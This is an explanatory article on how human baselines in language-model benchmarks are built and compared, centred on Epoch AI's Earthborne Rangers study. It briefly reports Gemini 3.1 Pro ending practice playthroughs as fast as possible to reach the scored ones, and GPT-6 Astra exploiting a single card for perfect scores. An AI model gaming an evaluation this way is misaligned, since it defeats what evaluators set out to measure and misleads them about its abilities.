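# Matched conditions and small human panels in language-model benchmarks

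## What a human baseline is and what it is asked to show

A human baseline is a score that people achieved on a benchmark, reported beside the scores of AI models for comparison. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, questions about pictures, or games with goals to reach. Most of the models are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then continue whatever text they receive, and many also accept images.

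An item is a single question, puzzle or goal in a benchmark. The score is usually the number or percentage of items that a person or model solves, though some benchmarks also reward efficiency, such as finishing in few moves.

A language model only produces text, so to play a game it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, passes on its actions, and determines what it can remember and which tools it has. The harness can change the result a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model, at the same effort setting, scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another on a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. The first harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long record of the model's work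 with a shorter summary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* scores models on objectives in a board game, with a maximum of 21. Suppose a model scores 12. That is a very good result if most people finish with 4, but a bad one if most finish with 19. Converting the score to 57% doesn't help, because the percentage depends on which objectives the makers chose. If they had added ten easy objectives that the model also reached, the same play would have scored 22 out of 31, or 71%.

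*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, likewise points out that a reader cannot tell how much risk a model's score of 60% indicates without a comparison. It prefers a human baseline but also accepts a comparison with a stronger model or a threshold that experts have agreed on. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends baselines for the same reason and says they should be statistically robust.

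*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the people who answered. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can now recover their methods.

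### Panels, novices and interface parity

A human baseline's panel is the group of people whose results make up the baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual games and puzzles, uses human baselines from four benchmarks, with panels of 486, 106, 16 and 2 people.

A novice is a participant with no previous experience of the particular task or game. Studies differ in how strictly they check this, and the word can cover very different people. The two-person panel in VISTA's list consisted of computer science graduate students, and the paper uses one of them as its reference for first-time human play. Such a student may have years of practice with other games despite never having seen this one.

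Interface parity means that people and models receive the same information and can take the same actions. An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They tested people on 960 items from ten image benchmarks under different viewing conditions. People were 66.9% accurate when the image flashed up for 80 milliseconds before they saw the question, and 81.0% accurate when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models that answered the same items, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat those with unlimited time, so whether most models outdo people on these items depends on the viewing condition.

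### One panel, several human scores

Even when the conditions are settled, a panel does not produce a single human score. In a hypothetical panel, five people each try the same ten items.

| Person | Items solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Ben | 1, 7, 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Chloe | 1, 2, 9 | 3 of 10 |
| David | 1, 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 of 10 |

The best-human score is the highest score by any one panel member, here Ana's 60%. The average-human score is the mean over all members. The five members gave 15 correct answers in total, or 3 each on average, which makes 30%. The pooled human score is the share of items that at least one member solved. Someone solved every item, so the pooled score is 100%. Some studies count an item only if at least two members solved it. Only items 1 and 2 meet that requirement, so the pooled score drops to 20%, below the average-human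 score.

A model that solves five of these items is well above the average human, slightly below the best human, and at half the pooled human score. The pooled score of 100% needs the most careful interpretation, because nobody on the panel came near it. It is the score the panel would get as a team if it always knew which member's answer was right.

Real panels show similar spreads. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people, four people attempted each of 315 candidate items without calculators or web search. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time, but all four people were right on only 50.5% of the items. The makers then dropped every item that fewer than three people had solved and kept 136 of the rest. Individual accuracy on those 136 items was higher, at 90.8%, because the makers had selected them partly using the same answers.

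### Four claims that lean on a baseline

Researchers use human baselines to support claims of quite different strength, and a panel that is good enough for one claim may be useless for another.

The most modest claim a human baseline can support is that a person can do the task at all. Checking this guards against broken or ambiguous items, and one or two clean successes per item are enough. The ARC Prize Foundation describes such a check in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them independently finished all its levels on first contact. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore a pooled human score, guaranteed by the rule for admitting games. As many as eight of the ten players could have failed any given game.

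Readers can mistake a solvability check for a measure of how well people perform. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' own participants scored 60.6% on a sample of its items, even though they saw the question first and had no time limit. The fixed-size screen probably explains part of the difference, since some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues also note that the published figure was meant only to show that people could solve the tasks.

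A second use of a baseline is to show how well a typical newcomer does. One person's success cannot show this. Researchers need a panel of people who are new to the task and resemble a specific population, and they must count those who failed or gave up. Burnell and colleagues suggest using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of that sample that a model outperforms. Few benchmarks come close to this. Two graduate students cannot represent newcomers in general. ARC-AGI-3 has a far larger panel, but the reference player in its scoring is a middling one among those who completed the level. That player is a typical successful newcomer, and is probably better than the typical person who attempted the level.

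A baseline may also be meant to show that a skilled person can reach a certain level. A single well-documented performance can be enough for this, provided that the person had the practice, the time and a reason to try hard. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the expert line of 20 out of 21 came from one experienced player. Such a result shows that the level is within human reach, but not how many people could reach it or whether someone else could score higher. Burnell and colleagues are wary of using a sample's maximum as a standard because its uncertainty is difficult to quantify. The best performer in a panel of novices is also not an expert. Ana, in the example above, may just have been the quickest learner or the luckiest of the five.

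The boldest claim is that people have an ability that models lack. Supporting it requires a fair measurement of people, a fair measurement of models on the same scale, and some reason to think that the missing ability, rather than something else about the test, produced the gap. In early 2026 the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. These figures measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the models' score depends on how few actions they take. The score for each level is the ratio of the reference player's action count to the model's, squared, so a model that finishes a level in twice as many actions gets 25% for it.

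The gap was still real. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level within the limit would have scored at least about 4%. Models that scored below 1% were therefore finishing very little within the limit.

It is harder to say whether the earlier models lacked an ability. Within months, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels when run with the harness that preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize. The newer model may be better, so this does not prove that the earlier models had the ability all along. But GPT-6 Astra scored much lower in the plainer harness, which shows that the software around a model can account for a large part of a shortfall against people.

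### The steps of a comparison

Designers who compare people with models make a series of decisions, and it helps to consider them in order because later steps don't correct an early mistake. The first decision is what each side sees. A person may look at a coloured board while the model receives a block of text, and one may get rules or hints that the other does not.

Researchers next decide what each side may use, including memory, notes, tools, time and the number of attempts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task under conditions matched to the model's "as closely as practicable". The people had a flexible four-hour limit and could use an AI coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were being compared with. This is defensible as a way to match tools, but the resulting human baseline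 is a score for people who had a model's help, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the word "human" in a table.

The researchers then decide who takes part, how to recruit them, what to tell them and what to pay them. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and what motivated them to do well. Motivation matters because a panel that does not try produces a low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, or more dangerous, than it is.

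Researchers then have to combine the results into a best, average or pooled score and estimate its precision. In a small panel, one person can change the score a lot. If Ana had been ill on the day of the invented test, the best-human score would have fallen from 60% to 30%, the average from 30% to 22.5%, and the pooled score from 100% to 60%. A larger panel reduces the effect of such accidents, but it does not correct a mismatch from an earlier step. Showing a picture to a thousand people for 80 milliseconds each would give a very precise measure, but only of what people can do at a glance.

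The last step is to interpret the gap between human and model scores. A score measures performance, which is what a person or a model did under the conditions of one test. Inferring competence, which is what they are able to do, requires further argument.

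## A full example: fifteen people and a board game played through text

In July and August 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, paid people to play a board game through nearly the same text interface that it gives to language models. Epoch documented most of its decisions, including the ones it later reversed, so readers can follow the comparison from start to finish. Epoch changed the rules of the game a month after the last participant finished, which makes part of the comparison harder to interpret.

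Epoch built EBR-bench to test whether models get better at an unfamiliar task by repeating it and taking notes. Epoch regards this kind of improvement as a stand-in for learning on the job.

### The game

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and pursues missions, mostly by playing cards. A full campaign covers 20 to 25 in-game days. EBR-bench uses only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can reach up to 21 objectives in those five days, such as completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain events. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning, so weak visual perception can't be the main reason for a low score.

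Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. The player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might reach twice the score of the weakest.

The deck is also the player's health and clock. When a creature or obstacle harms the player, cards move from the top of the deck to a separate pile. This is called fatigue, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds per day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the leading models when the benchmark came out, lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted about 7.7 rounds. These figures fit a 24-card deck if the player also draws one card each round, since the expert would then use 1.6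 cards per round and last 15 rounds. The expert thus had about twice as many rounds as the models to reach objectives, and Epoch considered this the main limit on the models' scores.

### What a model gets

A model starts with a prompt that explains the experiment, the scoring and the available tools, and includes a condensed version of the rules. It can look up cards, view the map, get routes from a text-based tool, and read the full rulebook and a glossary. It also has a folder for notes.

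The notes are essential because a run is much too long for the model to keep in view. Under the current settings, compaction happens whenever the record reaches 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which occurs several times in a single playthrough. Notes are the only reliable way for a model to keep specific information after compaction.

A run consists of ten playthroughs. In the prompt, Epoch tells the model that only the last two count and that it can use the first eight to explore and learn. The run's score, which Epoch calls the topline score, is the better of the last two. Epoch now does five separate runs per model, and did ten in some earlier experiments.

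In August 2026, Epoch tested how much the compaction setting affects the result by comparing the 250,000-token threshold with a higher one, close to the most each model can read at once.

| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold | The same change in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
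| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

For a while Epoch ran every model at both thresholds and published the better result. In September it went back to the lower threshold for all models except the Claude Fable series, partly to save money, but it kept the better result for the older runs. This gives the models in those runs a small advantage, because picking the better of two noisy results partly selects for luck. The human participants played under only one set of conditions.

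### The human study

When EBR-bench came out, Epoch's only human data were what one experienced player remembered of the playthrough behind the expert line of 20. Epoch roughly guessed that newcomers would complete 0 to 8 objectives on a first playthrough, probably towards the lower end. It relied on this guess when it suggested that leading models probably start out better than many inexperienced people.

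The main study ran from July 15 to August 15. Epoch recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, which makes the panel a convenience sample. Their experience with games in general and with Earthborne Rangers in particular varied, so the panel's average does not represent the score of a typical first-time player.

Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A topline score of at least 10, which Epoch labelled "better than AI", added 25% to their pay, and a score of at least 15, labelled "expert performance", raised the bonus to 50%. If the bonus applied to all hours, a participant who worked all 60 would earn between $1,800 and $2,700, depending on their score. The limit allowed an average of six hours per playthrough, which seems enough even for a slow learner. Pay for this one game would have cost $40,500 if all fifteen people had used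 their full hours and earned the top bonus.

Like the models, the participants had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Because ten playthroughs is a lot to ask of someone with a job, Epoch let participants finish early if they first announced that their next two playthroughs would count. Without the announcement, people could have waited for a lucky playthrough and then stopped. Even so, participants who finished early had less practice than the models and could start their scored playthroughs when they felt ready.

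The models had no such option, but in the experiments before launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes got around this by ending several practice playthroughs as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

Two of the 15 participants dropped out early, and Epoch excluded them, so the human baseline describes 13 people. If the two left because they were doing badly, the average is too high. Suppose the 13 averaged 10 objectives and the other two would have reached 3 each. The average for all 15 would then have been 9.1. The two may have had other reasons for abandoning a commitment of up to 60 hours, and Epoch doesn't say why they left.

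### Making the two sides match

The participants played on a private website that used the same game engine as the models' version. They too played through text, but Epoch put card information into boxes and coloured some of the keywords to make the page more tolerable. This gave people no extra information, although it probably helped them find things. Epoch strongly encouraged participants not to look for help on the internet, but did not prevent it. It argues that the internet has little useful advice on this version of the game, which is plausible for an obscure game in an unusual digital form.

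Most of the later adjustments applied to the models. On July 27, while the human study was under way, Epoch changed a model's score from the mean of the last fifth of its playthroughs to the better of the last two, the rule it was using for people. A model that finishes with 6 and 10 objectives gets 8 under the old rule and 10 under the new one, so model scores from before the change aren't comparable with the human baseline.

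Epoch also changed the models' interface and prompt. The text given to the models had always included the contents of the discard piles. Epoch moved these behind a separate tool call to make the interface more like the one for people. It also added to the prompt that a human expert had reached 20 objectives.

Epoch also clarified the models' prompt around August 21, after the human study had ended. The participants' instructions had made it clear that they had to discover the 21 objectives themselves, but the models' earlier prompt was less clear about this. A player who doesn't realise that there are hidden objectives has less reason to look for them, so models that Epoch tested before the change and never reran may have lower scores than they would have had with the participants' instructions. Epoch doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

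### What the people scored

Epoch added the human results to the benchmark's page on August 19 but later removed most of them. The page now shows only two reference lines, for the average participant and the top participant, and refers readers to a thread on the social network X for details.

The highest score by any person so far is 21 out of 21. The earlier expert had scored 20, so the perfect score probably came from a participant in the study. In its description of the panel, Epoch doesn't say whether that participant was new to the game or had played it for years.

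With a panel of such mixed experience, the average alone can mislead. If seven participants had reached 5 objectives and six had reached 17, the average would be 10.5, and nobody would have scored near it. A model that reached 11 objectives would be above average but would have beaten only the seven weaker players.

The top line is the best result from 26 playthroughs by 13 people, and the best of many results tends to be high partly through luck. A model's score comes from repeated runs of one model, so it makes sense to compare its typical score with the average participant and its best run with the top participant. A model whose typical score is below the top line may still be better at the game than most of the participants.

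### Measuring learning in people and in models

EBR-bench tests learning, so Epoch wants to know how much a player improved as well as the final score. Epoch had to measure improvement differently for people and models.

Epoch tests models with two kinds of run. The normal run has ten playthroughs, though for a time Epoch also did runs of 18. The short run has only two, and the model is prompted to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the topline score from the normal run minus the one from the short run. A model that reaches 9 objectives in the normal run and 6 in the short one has a learning score of 3. Epoch calls this an "ablated" learning score because the short run removes the opportunity to practise.

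This works because a model starts every run from the same state. A person can't forget the game after playing it twice, so for people Epoch subtracted the better score from the first two playthroughs from the better score in the two that counted. A participant who began with 3 and 5 objectives and finished with 11 and 9 would have a learning score of 6.

Epoch acknowledges that this may exaggerate how much people learned. Participants knew that their first playthroughs didn't count, and their bonuses depended only on the last two. They had good reason to try unfamiliar cards or wander around the map, even if they completed fewer objectives as a result. If the participant in the example could have reached 7 objectives at the start by playing for points, the true improvement was 4 rather than 6.

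Epoch replies that the game is so hard to learn that early scores would be low in any case, and that its review of the records of people's games found nobody who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways. The records make it unlikely that the human learning scores are mostly an artefact. They don't rule out a smaller bias, because people can earnestly try to learn about the objectives and still score less than they would if they were trying to score.

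The method may also miss some human learning. Its starting point is the better of two playthroughs, so anything a person learns during the first and uses in the second counts as ability they already had. Epoch estimated that people need a couple of hours of effortful play to absorb the rules, which is about the length of one playthrough. The method misses early learning in the models' short runs too, but it misses more for whichever side learns faster at the beginning. Participants who already knew the game also had less left to learn, which lowers the panel's average improvement.

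Epoch could use the same method for models and people. It could compare the first and last playthroughs of a model's normal run, as it did for people. Exploratory early play would then affect both learning scores, though perhaps not equally. Or it could recruit a second panel, give each member two playthroughs, and tell them to score as high as they can. That would match the models' method more closely, but it would be expensive, and with so few people in each panel, differences in talent could easily hide differences in learning.

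### An outside audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine EBR-bench. The audit, dated July 31, covered the original version, which Epoch had replaced four days earlier. Epoch reports that the auditors found no particular flaws in the game as a task and called it "extremely well constructed". They were more critical of it as a test of learning, because they thought the arrangements for notes and compaction kept models from doing as well as they could. Models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, and left contradictions in them.

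The auditors suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, giving them many more playthroughs, and using the same compaction method for every model. They also proposed runs without notes or compaction, to isolate the effect of each. Epoch considers its two-playthrough runs a practical approximation of these, but it declined most of the other suggestions. It argues that keeping good notes and coping with compaction are part of the ability it wants to measure. Longer runs had made little difference for their cost. Epoch also prefers to let each model use its developer's own compaction method, since the model would probably use that in practice.

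This is a reasonable position for a benchmark of how models perform "out of the box", as Epoch puts it. But it affects the comparison with people, because no participant had most of their memory replaced by a summary mid-game. Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

The auditors also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed on August 27. The human study had ended 12 days earlier, so the participants played with the bug and newer models play without it. Epoch doesn't say whether the bug affected anyone's score.

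### From "no improvement" to learning from practice

The results changed quickly. In Epoch's launch report of July 1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game 30 times in a row without improving. Models had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because newer ones started from a higher level. The models also explored very little. Depending on the model, a single type of deck accounted for between half and all of the practice playthroughs. Even a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), announced the benchmark that month as "A board game AI can't master".

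Epoch warned in July that a different setup might improve the models' performance. But some quick trials with other harnesses had made no significant difference, and the first learning scores, from late July, were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI page that summarises the work of one of the benchmark's researchers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this a creative way to break the benchmark. Epoch banned the card on September 22, and GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from runs without it.

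Epoch now says that leading models since GPT-6 Astra perform above the median participant on average and occasionally as well as the top one. It doesn't specify whether this applies to games with or without the card.

In the same update, Epoch introduced a version in which a model can direct up to four assistant models that play separate games at the same time. Epoch had noticed that models kept trying the same strategies and hoped that assistants would help them explore more. Nobody in the human study could play four games at once, so the ordinary version, in which one model plays alone, remains the better match for people. The leaderboard also uses the ordinary version.

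By October, models were clearly learning something. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Later in the year, Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The omission of Claude Opus 5.5 is a little odd, but may be because its five-objective gain came from one particular setting.

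"Almost as much as humans" compares two learning scores, so errors in either score affect it. If Ou used the methods Epoch describes for its human study, the human figure may be too high because early play was exploratory. In that case the models are closer to people than the title suggests, and may even have caught up. If people do much of their learning in the first few hours, the human figure is too low instead. The change since July, from models that gained nothing from practice to models that gain several objectives, is much larger than these uncertainties.

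### The banned card

Epoch banned the card because it let a player bypass much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch feared that if the card were allowed, the benchmark would mainly test whether a model could find "one weird trick".

However, finding the strongest card is a large part of learning a game in which players build their own decks. In July, Epoch had criticised models for exploring too few decks, and GPT-6 Astra then found an option that earlier models had used without realising its potential. Epoch calls the approach legitimate. But if more than half of a model's attempts at a benchmark are perfect, the scores can't be used to tell that model apart from a better one, so Epoch had to act to keep the test useful.

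The top human participant had used the same card, so the top line on Epoch's chart comes from a game with the card, while new models play without it. Epoch found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, which supports comparing older and newer models with each other. Epoch reports no similar check for people, and the ban may matter much more to a player who can exploit the card, so the result for models doesn't support comparing new models with the human baseline.

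Nobody knows what the top participant would have scored without the card. It might still have been 21, or 19 with another strong deck, or only 14 or 15 if the card was worth six or seven objectives. A new model that scores 17 is four objectives below the top score, but it could be as good as that participant or better.

The average line is less vulnerable than the top line. Suppose only the top participant relied on the card and would have scored 15 without it. The average of the 13 participants would fall by six thirteenths, or about half an objective. The top line would fall to 15 or to the score of the next-best participant, whichever was higher. The average would fall further if several participants had discovered the card, but Epoch mentions only the top participant's use of it, so it is hard to be sure whether others did.

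The ban may also affect the comparison of learning. A participant who discovered the card during practice would have gained a lot between the early and final playthroughs, and this gain is part of the human learning score. A model can't make that discovery under the new rules, since Epoch removed the card from both the game and the reference material. If Ou's models played without the card, this would be another reason to think they compare better with people than the learning scores indicate.

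Repeating the human study without the card would be hard. The original participants have already had up to ten playthroughs, so a second round would not measure how they learn an unfamiliar game. New participants would cost as much as the first group and would be different people. Epoch could search the records of the original games to see who had used the card and how much it contributed, but could not learn from them what those players would have done without it.

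A simpler solution is to compare the top line with models that play under the old rules. Epoch plans to keep running new models with the card allowed, as a side experiment, but it leaves these results off its charts. GPT-6 Astra has already played with the card, and it matched the best human score of 21 on more than half of its attempts.

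## Giving people and models the same text and information

Epoch gave people and models the same card information in Earthborne Rangers, but people saw it in boxes with coloured keywords. Whether this counts as the same interface depends on which of three standards is used.

People and models have the same information if both receive the same facts about the task. They have the same rendering if those facts also arrive in the same form, such as identical text or an identical picture. They have the same ease of reading if neither side needs much more effort, or makes many more mistakes, than the other when taking in the facts.

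These standards can conflict. If a Finn and a Briton each get the rules of a game in their own language, they have the same information and find it about equally easy to read, but the text differs. Giving both of them the Finnish rules would make the text identical, but a Briton who doesn't read Finnish couldn't play.

### One grid, two renderings

Suppose a puzzle shows people a black square with a blue T in the middle. The model gets the same grid as numbers, with a note that 0 means black and 1 means blue:

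```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The picture and the numbers contain the same information, since each can be converted into the other. People could probably solve a small grid from the numbers too. But a 30 by 30 grid has 900 numbers, and with ten colours few people would notice a shape or symmetry that they would see at once in the picture. Giving people raw numbers would therefore lower the human baseline for reasons that have little to do with solving the puzzle.

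A model reads the numbers as one long line, so in the larger grid a square and the square directly below it are about 30 numbers apart. This makes vertical shapes harder to find, but the model receives every colour exactly. With a picture, it first has to recognise the colours and the borders between squares, and it may lose detail. When Kang and colleagues cut the number of pieces that the small model Qwen2.5-7B uses to represent an image from 1,280 to 16, its accuracy on their image questions fell from 88% to 76%. That is a drastic cut, and the best model in the study scored 93.5%, so a picture needn't be a serious handicap for a recent model.

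Writing colors as numbers also gives them an order they don't have in the picture, so a model may waste effort on patterns in the size of the numbers.

| People get | Model gets | Same information | Same rendering | Same ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Numbers | Yes | No | Roughly |
| Numbers | Numbers | Yes | Yes | No, people are at a disadvantage |
| Picture | Picture | Yes, if the model receives enough detail | Yes | Depends on how well the model sees |
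| Both | Both | Yes | Yes | Roughly, since each side can use the form it reads better |

The right format depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether a model can work out the rule behind a puzzle, it makes sense to give people the picture and the model the numbers, so that neither fails just because the puzzle is hard to read. To find out how well a model would do a job that people do by looking at a screen, both should get the picture. Giving both only the numbers makes sense for work that people do in that form, such as checking a spreadsheet.

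Designers can check how easy a puzzle is to read with a simple control task, such as naming the colour in the fourth row and second column. If a model often gets this wrong, its failures on the puzzle are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

Researchers can also vary the format of a task and keep everything else the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) describes such an experiment with models in three simulated environments: a household, a web shop and a science laboratory. The models act through either structured tool calls or typed commands, with the same available actions, information, starting situation and step limit. Any systematic difference in scores must then come from the format. Researchers could do the same with people by giving half the panel the information as a picture and the other half as numbers, although splitting a small panel would leave very few people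 in each half.

### Instructions, rules and reference material

Instructions seem the easiest thing to match, because a designer can give people and models the same text. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of conversational games built around this idea. A program called the Game Master opens each game with the rules, passes each turn to the right player, checks the reply and keeps score. Each player can be a model or a person. In Taboo, for instance, one player describes a word without using it or any of several related words, and a partner has three guesses.

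Every model gets exactly the same prompts. Chalamalasetti and colleagues did not tune them to any model, but made sure that GPT-3.5 seemed able to follow them. The prompts explain the rules but not the strategy, so the player has to realise, for example, that repeating a wrong guess is pointless.

The same text doesn't guarantee the same knowledge of the game. In *clembench-2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) first measured human performance by playing the games themselves. They formed pairs so that nobody played a game whose words or pictures they had helped create. But by then they all understood the games well, whereas the models had only the prompt. The paper rightly calls the result human expert performance rather than average performance.

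People and models also receive instructions differently. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, point out that people may learn the rules, decide to play and play at separate times, whereas a model must do all of this in one prompted conversation. A person who has heard the rules explained and asked a question about them is better prepared than the text alone would make them.

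Players also need reference material in long games. If one side can search the rulebook and the other has to remember it, they don't have the same information in practice, even if both read it once at the start.

### What each side can see

The description of the current state is harder to match for pictures than for text. Kang and colleagues also tested two conditions between the brief glimpse and the unlimited view with the question known in advance. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 online participants.

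| | Image shown for 80 milliseconds | Image shown until the person moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance raised people's scores by 5.2 percentage points when they could take their time, but by only 1.8 when they saw the image briefly. This is expected, since knowing where to look helps less when there is little time to look. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks, which has questions about everyday scenes, scores differed by 24.4 points between the worst and best conditions.

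Kang and colleagues also controlled image size. Online participants first adjusted a box on the screen until it matched a credit card, which let the software show images at the same physical size on every monitor. They were told to sit 22 inches away. Another 20 people did the experiment in person, with a chin rest to keep the distance constant. Size affected accuracy much less than viewing time did. Accuracy was only 2.7 points higher for images 6.7 inches wide than for images 2.5 inches wide.

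The number of answer options mattered more. Most of the experiment gave people and models two options per question, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. For 192 items, Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options and tested 33 new participants. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition, and the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26. A human score from a two-option test therefore isn't comparable to a model score from a four-option test, even if the images and questions are identical.

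Of the four viewing conditions, Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and giving people unlimited time, because this is closest to how models take the test. The match is still imperfect because the image disappeared before people chose an answer, so they couldn't look back at it while comparing the options. People also typically looked for only about two to three seconds in the conditions without a short limit. The 81.0% therefore describes people who looked quickly without being rushed. More careful people might do better, and Kang and colleagues say the score is not a ceiling. For images with small details, they recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

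Kang and colleagues tried to match the human viewing conditions by instructing 12 models to imitate them, for example by telling a model to answer as a person would after an 80-millisecond glimpse. These instructions changed a model's accuracy by at most 3 points, compared with 14 points for people who actually saw the images under those conditions.

Readers can't check any of this for most published baselines. Of the 49 human baselines in the audit by Kang and colleagues, 47 included a score. Forty of these scores were above 70%, and such scores often served to justify the benchmark by showing that people found it easy. Only the report on V\* gave the screen resolution, and time limits were just as rare. GPT-4o helped find the relevant passages for the audit, and one of the researchers checked every entry.

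A human baseline can be accurate even when its published description lacks details. Winoground is a benchmark of easily confused captions. Its published human score is 89.5%, two points above the 87.5% that Kang and colleagues measured in their best viewing condition. For MMVP, another image benchmark, the published score of 95.7% is 13 points above their result. These comparisons are approximate because the item samples and answer formats differed.

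### The list of allowed actions

People and models both need to know which actions are possible, and they should face the same consequences for choosing an impossible one. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, matched the instructions but not the handling of impossible actions. Their game has four buttons, each showing red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to pick the odd one out. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable.

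People played a graphical version that didn't let them press an unavailable button. Models played in text and could name an unavailable button or give an answer that the program couldn't read. Guiomar and colleagues sensibly don't treat the rate of invalid choices as a difference between people and models, since people couldn't make invalid choices.

But the mismatch may affect other results too. A round with an invalid choice seems to yield no evidence, so the model has less evidence for its final answer. People identified the right button in about 61% of games, roughly as often as the best models, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Some of that gap may come from wasted rounds rather than poor choices. Guiomar and colleagues repeated one analysis without the games that contained invalid presses, but it compared models with and without extended reasoning,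 not models with people. A designer could remove the problem by letting a model choose again after an invalid answer, or measure it by making people type their choices as well.

In clembench, people and models both have to follow the format. Players must begin their messages with a word such as "GUESS:", and the Game Master ends the game if they keep getting the format wrong. The benchmark's overall score is the share of games played to the end multiplied by their average quality of play. A model that finishes 70% of its games with an average quality of 90 gets 63.

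This overall score can mix failures to follow the format with failures at the game itself. In a game about identifying small pictures, Beyer and colleagues found that one version of Llama 3 finished every game in English and none in Turkish. The model couldn't keep to the format in Turkish, so we can't tell from the zero whether it could have identified the pictures. The human players in the study finished every game, so the quality score is a fairer comparison of skill at the games than the overall score.

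### Feedback after an action

A message such as "wrong" helps much less than one that explains the mistake. *TEXTGAMES* (Hudi, Winata and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain from explanations on eight kinds of text puzzle, including anagrams, sudoku and drawing a map of islands with typed characters. After a wrong answer, a grading program explains the error and the model can try again, up to three answers in total. On the hard puzzles with a one-line answer, o3-mini solved 45.1% with its first answer and 78.0% within three.

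Hudi and colleagues built a website where people played the same games as the models, with the same grading system. The website recorded how often people solved a puzzle, how many attempts they needed and how long they took. Comparing first answers avoids the effect of feedback. The table gives averages over the four games in each group, calculated from the published results.

| Puzzles | People, first answer | o3-mini, first answer |
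|---|---|---|
| One-line answers, easy | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| One-line answers, medium | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| One-line answers, hard | 62.9% | 45.1% |
| Grids and lists, easy | 83.4% | 87.8% |
| Grids and lists, medium | 89.3% | 66.5% |
| Grids and lists, hard | 77.4% | 20.6% |

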